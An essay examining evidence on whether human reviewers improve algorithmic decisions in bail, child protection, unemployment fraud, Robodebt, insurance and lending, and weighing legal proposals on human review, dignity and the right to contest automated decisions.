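The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic characteristics. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

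Public scrutiny did not make the judges more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges followed advice to detain much more often just before they faced re-election, but misconduct by defendants changed little. After the election, the judges returned to their earlier practice.

### Social workers who can check the file

The child-protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, must decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be neglected. Since August 2016, its call screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from records of earlier reports, criminal cases and public services. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the system wrong data, such as zeros where a family had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, uses this error to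 study whether staff notice when a score is wrong.

One study of 11,802 reports compared families for whom screeners saw the same score, although the scores should have differed. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, screeners sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose risk the system had understated, and to about 30% of the others. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, and for 15% in the second. So the screeners seem to have spotted families who needed help, and not just families with long files.

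Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated families with mistaken scores less often only among the highest scores, where refusing to investigate required a supervisor's approval. There they corrected some of the mistakes, ordering visits to 57% of the families the system had marked by mistake for near-automatic investigation, compared with 66% of all the families it had marked.

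The screeners could do this because they did not depend on the score. They heard the allegation, could open the county's records themselves, and had learned the job before they had the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after a tool is in place will be as good at it.

#### Race and the Allegheny score

A second group of researchers, led by Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton, asked whether the screeners made the system fairer. They compared the screeners' actual decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, gave these figures:

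| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Most screeners said they were not trying to reduce racial gaps. They thought the tool scored people too highly for having had contact with public services, which poor and Black families have more often. They looked at what the records meant. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), GroupLens' account of the research, quotes one worker as saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

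The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool. Relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating 58% of all the children, far more than the screeners did, and the county probably lacked the staff for that. A higher cut-off would have produced a different gap. The accuracy results are also fragile, because the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate with the corrected data.

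Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the county never meant to use the tool without people. Using records from 2010 to 2020, they compared Black and white families before and after the county introduced it. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 percentage points, and the gap in removing children from home shrank by 1.7 points, or almost half. Two of the three researchers helped to design the tool, so they have an interest in its success. Still, their finding is compatible with the earlier one, because screeners may have been fairer than the tool alone and also fairer with it than without it.

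#### A randomised trial

The best field evidence comes from a child-protection agency in Colorado, where teams of about five workers meet each morning to decide which of the latest reports to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in which the teams could see a risk score for a randomly chosen set of families but not for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers used hospital records to see what happened to them.

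Children were 21% less likely to be admitted to hospital with an injury when their family's score was available to the team. The teams made better choices about which families to investigate, without investigating more of them or simply picking those with the highest scores. When a team had the score, the children it decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score spent less effort on family history and could pay more attention to recent changes, such as who had custody. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, including those where the notes recorded some uncertainty.

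This trial gave software to people who already made the decisions, so it did not directly test the effect of adding human review to automated decisions. The law did not allow Grimon and Mills to let the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated how well it would have done, using assumptions that favoured it. The teams with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The teams also appear to have been fairer, since relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

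### Clerks who left the profile alone

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to GISWatch, a publication on technology and rights, a member of staff interviewed each person, and the computer gave each answer 0 to 8 points and added them up. People in the third profile had the least chance of help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and people from rural areas were more likely to be put in it.

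Clerks were supposed to make the final decision, but they changed fewer than 1% of the profiles. They left the rest unchanged even though, in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

Much of the human review in this national system was probably rubber-stamping. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that many clerks simply accepted the computer's decision. But others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who helps someone choose the answers that lead to a better profile has no need to override the result. The override rate therefore understates how much clerks influenced decisions, though it is no evidence that the official safeguard worked. This informal influence also leaves no record and depends on whether the clerk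 likes the person.

### Mistakes that people and software shared

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings were wrong, a figure that many later accounts repeat. It came from a partial review of findings that the computer had made alone. The complete review, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), allows a comparison between those cases and the ones that also went to an investigator:

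| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators' findings were much more reliable, but the investigators may not have caused the whole difference. Cases were not assigned at random, so the investigators may have received the ones with stronger evidence. Some of the computer's mistakes also came from a data import fault, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

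Fraud also requires intent, which wage records do not show but an investigator could ask about. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

Even so, the agency later reversed almost 10,000 fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the reversals made by the time reviewers had finished about half of the investigators' cases. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. The federal government later disallowed this method. In another 15%, the reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. Most of the errors therefore came from a bad rule, which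 the investigators applied just as the computer did.

Australia made the same mistake with a longer period. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would count her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported nothing, and would calculate that she owed money. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices and that raising debts this way was illegal. In 2020 the government cut the debts it had raised through averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that followed.

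IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer who took the inquiry's main message to be that there "should have been a human in the loop". His point holds if the official would have phoned the student's employer and asked for her payslips, but an official who only had to check the division would have sent the same letter, as Michigan's investigators did.

Humans also reviewed the debts when people complained. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal ruled against averaging many times while the scheme continued. Each ruling could help the person who brought the case, but the department kept using averaging for everyone else.

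In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials and judges were involved throughout. From 2013, the tax authority used software to score applications for risk of error or fraud, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the high-risk files by hand, without being told why the software had picked them. If parents could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

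Human review failed these families at two points. The officials who checked the files could not correct for the effect of nationality on the selection because they could not see it. The judges knew how harsh the repayments were, but for years they believed that the law required such repayments. Replacing the software with a random draw would have made the selection fairer, but the repayments would have been just as ruinous.

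### Who appeals, and who wins

Most people who could ask for a review don't. Medicare Advantage plans, private health plans mainly for older Americans, fully or partly denied about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, according to data the insurers gave the government. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers changed their decision in 81.7% of the appeals.

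As in *Mathews*, the figure covers only people who appealed, so it does not show that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. Only about 10% of all denials were successfully appealed. Based on the appeal figures alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if every patient who did not appeal was rightly refused, to about 98%, if all of them were wrongly refused.

Insurers on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied about 19% of claims for in-network care in 2023. Customers appealed fewer than 1% of those denials and won 44% of the appeals.

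Some appeals also succeed on new evidence, such as a test result that the insurer had not seen, so the original denial may have been reasonable. The figures do not show how many denials came from software. Medicare's rules require a doctor or another qualified professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it, so in many of these appeals, at least officially, one person is reviewing another person's decision.

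Michigan provides rare evidence about people who did not appeal, because the agency eventually reviewed their cases too. People appealed only 4,955 of nearly 68,000 fraud findings. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), an early review by the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had confirmed the fraud. The agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed.

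The error rate among appeals was higher than the overall rate, but by much less than one might expect. Most people who did not appeal had been wrongly accused, and many of them never had a fair chance to object because, as the auditor also found, the agency had not given people proper notice. The high error rate among people who did not appeal is a strong reason not to assume that those who accept a decision deserve it, though the result may not apply to systems with fewer errors.

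High reversal rates also occur without software. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the Michigan agency's decisions that reached them, including ordinary ones unrelated to fraud.

Online platforms handle complaints on a much larger scale. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in roughly the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. These reversals restored nearly 50 million posts, accounts and other items, or lifted restrictions on them. This helped many users, but the reversal rate doesn't measure overall accuracy, because users challenged only a small share of the billions of decisions platforms made in that time. The insurance figures have the same weakness. The total also combines decisions by software with decisions by human moderators.

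People who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in just over half of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed. They handled fewer than 2,000 disputes, so the people who used them were probably more determined than most and had stronger cases. But the platforms had often already rejected a complaint from the same person, which suggests that their own reviewers miss many mistakes.

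### What the useful reviewers knew

Reviewers corrected the system most clearly when they had facts it lacked and were free to act on them. Allegheny's screeners could hear the call and read the real records where the system had a false zero. Michigan reviewers who reached a claimant learned facts that were not in the wage files. A Dutch official with an unexplained warning, or a Polish clerk looking at a points total, had little basis for disagreeing with the computer.

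The bail judges show that extra facts are not enough. Most of them did worse than the algorithm even though they saw the defendant and knew the details of the charge. One difference is that screeners could check whether a family had a history, while judges had to predict what a defendant would do, and a forecast is harder to correct than a record. Working in a group may also have helped the screeners, as Grimon and Mills suspect, since a colleague can challenge a bad hunch.

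A loan officer who reviews the van owner's refusal would have to both establish facts and make a prediction. He can confirm from her accounts and her father's medical letters that her income fell because she was nursing him, which is information the scoring system could not have had. But he may be no better at predicting whether she will repay than the bail judges were at their predictions. That supports dividing the work, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, with the officer establishing the facts and the software making the forecast.

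If the rule itself is at fault, as it was in Michigan and Australia, even an officer who learns everything about the person affected can do little unless he is allowed to depart from the rule.

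## Can dignity be protected if human review does not improve decisions?

A clerk who approves everything the scoring system produces does not change its accuracy, but does not really consider the van owner either. A loan officer who studies her application and decides for himself does consider her, but he may be wrong more often than the software. In the earlier arithmetic, the reviewer lowered the software's accuracy from 90% to 89.5%, adding 50 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. If being considered has value apart from the result, someone has to judge whether that value justifies 50 more mistakes, which may affect other people.

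### Who may accept the price

If the van owner knows that the officer is a slightly worse judge than the software and asks for him anyway, she accepts the extra risk of a wrongful refusal. But wrongful approvals cost the bank money, which it will try to recover from other borrowers. Suppose all 50 extra mistakes were bad loans that lost €10,000 each. The bank would lose €500,000, or €50 for each of the 10,000 applicants. Many people would pay €50 to have someone hear them out before refusing them a loan they need for work, and the bank could charge only those who want this. But a fee would be a poor solution for people who are borrowing because they are short of money.

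Welfare claimants have a stronger case for human review because they cannot take their claim to another office. A claimant may choose a caseworker over more accurate software for her own claim. Taxpayers, through their legislature, may agree to pay some people who are not entitled to benefits so that everyone gets a hearing. Wrongly refusing a claimant who would have preferred the software is much harder to justify, because she is legally owed the money and never agreed to the risk. An agency can avoid this by making the caseworker optional, or by letting caseworkers overturn only refusals.

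The conflict between accuracy and dignity is more serious in a criminal court, where a mistake can cost someone years of freedom and the defendant has the strongest claim to be heard. The defendant's consent can't settle it, because a stranger may be hurt if the court wrongly releases a violent man. The public also can't consent on the defendant's behalf to a longer sentence than he deserves.

Crootof and colleagues suggest that the value of having a human judge might justify keeping one at the centre of sentencing, even if software predicted reoffending better. This is easier to accept because a sentence also reflects how much the offender is to blame. The harm is clearer in a bail hearing where the only question is whether the defendant will return to court and commit no crimes in the meantime. A judge who predicts this less accurately than software jails some people unnecessarily and releases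 others who go on to offend.

### How the price rises

The same reviewer adds more mistakes as the software improves. If the software is right 99% of the time, her involvement leads to 455 extra mistakes in 10,000 decisions, up from 50.

Software can be far more accurate than people, as a study that Microsoft published in the journal *Science* in October 2026 shows. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

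If a hospital used one of these physicians instead of the system for 10,000 of the hardest cases, 4,700 more patients would receive a wrong diagnosis. It is hard to believe that respect for patients requires this. A doctor could explain the system's diagnosis to the patient and discuss what to do about it without overriding it.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap in a real hospital. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, and the study did not include them. The physicians worked without the AI, so their results do not show how well they would have reviewed its answers. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare and a hospital study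 is planned.

Simulated cases also leave out much of what a person might contribute. A doctor at the bedside can see a patient wince or hear his wife contradict his account. Simulated patients also have no wishes to respect, while a real patient may reasonably refuse a test that would make a correct diagnosis more likely, because he is old and tired of hospitals.

Even so, the trend matters outside medicine. Сизов reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying AI models, and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents added to it. Banks and welfare offices can buy similar models, so their reviewers may face the same problem.

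### Hearing everyone and overturning little

The reviewer adds mistakes by overturning correct decisions, not by listening. Suppose the loan officer hears everyone but overturns the score only if he finds something he can check, such as an income figure from the wrong year or medical letters that explain a gap in earnings. He might then correct only 10% of the software's mistakes but wrongly overturn just 0.5% of its correct decisions.

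| Accuracy of the software | Reviewer who corrects 40% and spoils 5% | Reviewer who corrects 10% and spoils 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 more mistakes | 55 fewer mistakes |
| 99% | 455 more mistakes | About 40 more mistakes |

These rates are invented, but they show that giving applicants a hearing can reduce accuracy much less than the first reviewer's example suggested. At 90% accuracy, the cautious officer gives every applicant a hearing and also improves the decisions. At 99%, he makes them slightly worse, so dignity and accuracy conflict again, though less than they did with the first reviewer.

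The cautious officer hears out applicants who have no new facts and simply want him to trust them, but he almost always refuses them. If the van owner had brought a document with new facts that justified a different decision, the officer would have changed it, whereas the clerk would not have looked at the document. Because he is cautious, the officer also misses most of the software's mistakes, including some that a bolder colleague would have caught.

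### Seeming to have a human

An organisation that wants to avoid all these costs can hire people who merely appear to decide. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate whether a person really influences a decision from whether one seems to. This gives four combinations:

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": the loan officer who hears the applicant | "Skeuomorphic humanity": the ten-second clerk, or a chatbot that passes for a person |
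| **Only software seems to be involved** | "Faux automation": hidden workers who do what customers think software does | "Full automation": a refusal that openly comes from the scoring system |

A powerless clerk resembles a skeuomorph, a design feature that has lost its original function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a driver who tries to register a car and learns that the office accepts only a paper insurance card, not a digital one. Because a person delivers the news, the driver thinks a good argument or an emotional appeal might help, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

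A sham reviewer can wrong the van owner in ways that an openly automated decision does not. If the bank admits that software refused her, she can try another lender or complain to the regulator. If she meets the clerk, she may reveal private details of her father's illness to someone who has no power to act on them. She may also leave believing that the bank considered her explanation and found it inadequate, in which case the bank has deceived her as well as denied her a hearing.

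Sham review can also wrong the clerk who carries it out. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system she cannot control. If a loan refusal turns out to be discriminatory, the bank can point to the employee who approved it. The public also cannot properly debate whether banks should automate lending if they believe that people still make the decisions.

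Appearances can still matter. Judges must withdraw from cases even when they only seem biased, partly because people would otherwise lose faith in the courts. A person can also deliver news kindly without having any influence over it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention a family who were upset that a doctor on a robot's video screen had told a patient he was dying. They wanted someone in the room, though that would not have changed the prognosis.

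This suggests that the wrong is the pretence, not the lack of power. A clerk who cannot change the decision could still do a useful job honestly by admitting this, telling the van owner that the software refused her and why, and giving her the name of an officer who can change it.

Faux automation causes the opposite confusion. Expensify, a company that processes expense claims, hired workers online to type up receipts that customers believed software was reading. Similarly, if a bank blamed "the computer" for a prejudiced employee's refusals, applicants would demand a human reviewer even though they needed protection from the employee's prejudice.

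### Better machines instead of human reviewers

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the borrowers it rates at a 10% risk of default actually default. That is a weak requirement, since a bank could meet it by giving every applicant the average risk. Huq's proposal is stricter and would require, at a minimum, that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the common standards of its industry. People could enforce the right in court.

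Huq would limit machine decisions to subjects with enough past data and a measurable outcome. He did not expect software to handle ethical questions in the foreseeable future. These limits still leave a large role for software in lending, welfare and bail.

Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where a preference for human judgment led to worse decisions. The city had an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 it gave in to pressure from residents and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer defective pipes for the same effort. Residents may have had good reason to distrust the city, but choosing the wrong pipes does not seem to have protected anyone's dignity.

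The main objection to the right Huq proposes is that a system can be well calibrated across thousands of decisions and still be wrong about the van owner. She also cannot tell from one refusal whether the system is well calibrated. Huq wants the standard to include due process but leaves the details for later work, so it is unclear whether the van owner would get a chance to respond. "Common standards" may also be low if every lender buys similar software.

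The law professor Orly Lobel goes further in *Automation Rights* (2024), arguing that people should sometimes have a right to demand AI, and organisations a duty to use it, when it does better than humans. In some cases, she argues, the law should forbid people to intervene. She criticises lawmakers for comparing AI with perfection instead of with the people now doing the job. She would compare the two on results, access, how well their decisions can be explained, how easily their failures can be traced, how much they can improve, and who is liable.

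Her best example is from aviation, where aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. She also discusses Americans who are entitled to clear an old criminal record but have to apply for it. Automatic clearing would help those who never learn of the right or cannot manage the paperwork. Nobody needs a hearing before receiving something they want and are plainly owed, so these decisions are good candidates for full automation.

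Lobel's argument is weaker where people disagree about what a good decision is. Everyone on an aircraft wants it to avoid a collision, but judges and voters disagree about how much youth should shorten a sentence. Lobel partly allows for this by tying her case to "agreed upon goals", which excludes many of the most disputed decisions. She also gives no separate weight in her comparison to a person's chance to answer. A ban on intervention could also do practical harm. It would have stopped Allegheny's screeners from investigating families whose risk the system had understated because of bad data.

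### Deciding what the human is for

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers who require human involvement to specify what the person is supposed to do, but they take no side on whether people or machines should decide. Besides correcting errors and protecting dignity, a person might slow the system down, take over when it fails, accept responsibility, or help people use it. Some people are included only so that the organisation can say it has done something, or to protect jobs.

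Each role requires different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer who explains the decision needs to know how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. If a bank asks its loan officer to correct errors, it should measure how many wrong decisions he corrects and how many right ones he makes wrong. If his job is to give applicants a hearing, the bank should check whether he considered and answered what they said, even when he agreed with the software.

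This sensible advice would expose many sham reviewers, since few banks would openly say that they employ a clerk to take the blame. But specifying a reviewer's role does not settle whether it justifies any loss of accuracy. Crootof and colleagues themselves call giving up accuracy for dignity only "debatably worthwhile". A bank left to choose the role could also choose an undemanding one, such as explaining refusals, and so avoid the question of whether anyone should reconsider them.

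In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on human oversight without good evidence that people could provide it. He proposes requiring a government agency to first justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for a high-stakes decision, with evidence that any human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency would then have to publish the justification and win public approval before using the system. Green argues that adding a reviewer does not justify using an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

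Agencies could gather some of this evidence in a limited trial, as the child-protection agency in Colorado did. Green's plan would also protect people who never complain, because it would stop bad systems before they reach anyone. Its main weakness is that agencies would need evidence for a new system but not for the people it would replace. An agency could keep error-prone caseworkers indefinitely while it sought approval for more accurate software. Lobel would call this a double standard. Public approval may also fail to protect claimants whom most voters dislike.

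Green's test does not resolve the conflict over dignity either. An agency might show that its hearings treat people with respect but do not reduce errors. Green asks for evidence that oversight advances the values its supporters invoke, including dignity, but error rates would be much easier for an agency to report than evidence of respect.

### A right to contest, and people elsewhere in the system

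Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in 2021 for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process but extending to private companies. This right concerns what the affected person can do rather than whether an employee is present. The van owner could see why she was refused, dispute the reasons and receive an answer. A clerk's review of her file, however long, would not be enough if he never answered her.

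A right to contest fits Waldron's argument best of the six proposals because it protects the affected person's opportunity to present a view. Its main drawback is that it depends on people using it, and most of those wrongly accused of fraud in Michigan never appealed. It therefore needs good notices, help for people who cannot argue their own case, and some check on decisions that nobody contests. It also does not by itself settle whether a human must hear the dispute.

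In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, examines the various purposes of the European right to human review, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would secure human agency by involving people before, after and above the automated decision, as well as or instead of within it. In the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop may be a good start but often will not prevent bias or error.

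The Platform Work Directive, which adopted several of his research team's proposals, involves people before and after decisions in this way, but it also requires a person to decide whether to suspend a worker. Its drafters evidently thought that involving people only before and after was not enough for the most damaging decisions.

Moving human involvement away from individual decisions can also leave the person affected unheard. A union may persuade a delivery company to stop penalising couriers for late orders in general, but a courier whose account the company closes still wants to explain what happened in their own case. Calling Article 22 a total failure is also too harsh. The Amsterdam drivers used rights connected with it to get an explanation, and the Dutch regulator used the article itself to fine Uber. Both took years, a serious failing for people who had lost their income, but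 better enforcement could reduce the delay.

### Could a machine give the hearing?

If dignity mainly requires that applicants be heard and answered, the bank might meet that requirement with a language model and avoid the loan officer's mistakes. This would be a hearing only if what the van owner tells the model can change the result and the bank is bound by that change.

Hearings held by software are easier to test than a loan officer's, because nobody can make him forget what he heard and decide again. The bank or a regulator could run her case again without her explanation, or with a stronger one, and see whether the result changed. If it never changed for any applicant, the hearing was a sham. The test could show whether what people said made a difference, but not whether the model's stated reasons were its real ones.

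Some people may also prefer to explain themselves to a machine. Huq cites Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. A disability claimant who has to describe how she uses the toilet may feel the same. In the experiments on court decisions, a hearing made an algorithm seem fairer too, though participants still preferred a human judge.

A model may be easier than a loan officer to persuade with a false story, and applicants who write well may gain an unfair advantage, though loan officers have the same weaknesses. A polite model can also make a worthless procedure pleasant, so the bank should tell applicants that they are talking to software and what the software has the power to change.

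A larger difficulty arises when the applicant objects to the rule itself. The van owner might accept all the figures and argue that banks should not count time spent caring for a parent as a sign of unreliability. A model that must apply the bank's rule can only explain it to her. The bank needs a way to pass such arguments to people who can change the rule, and it should have some duty to answer them. Michigan's investigators and the early Dutch judges did little to help people because they, too, applied a bad rule.

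In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto question EU law's assumption that people are special. We may trust human deciders partly because we are used to their faults, and so keep bad practices that well-designed software would improve. This is a fair warning against rejecting machine hearings out of habit, but it does not refute the view that listening requires a mind that can understand and care about what a person says. On that view, the bank's model would give the van owner a useful procedure but not a hearing, so the bank should offer her the cautious loan officer and bear the cost of his few extra mistakes.

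Without that added belief, Waldron's argument allows the machine hearing if the hearing is genuine. The Kantian argument supports honesty about who or what is deciding, because an organisation that fakes a hearing manipulates the person it claims to respect. Individual justice concerns the evidence for an accusation, so it limits both human and machine deciders.

Only the argument from role reversal rules out a machine judge altogether, however good its hearings are. Those who accept the argument would keep human judges and jurors in criminal courts even if they made 50 or 455 more mistakes in 10,000 than a machine. If they think some number of extra mistakes would be too many, they must treat self-rule as one value to weigh against others, including the freedom of people whom a more accurate court would not have convicted.
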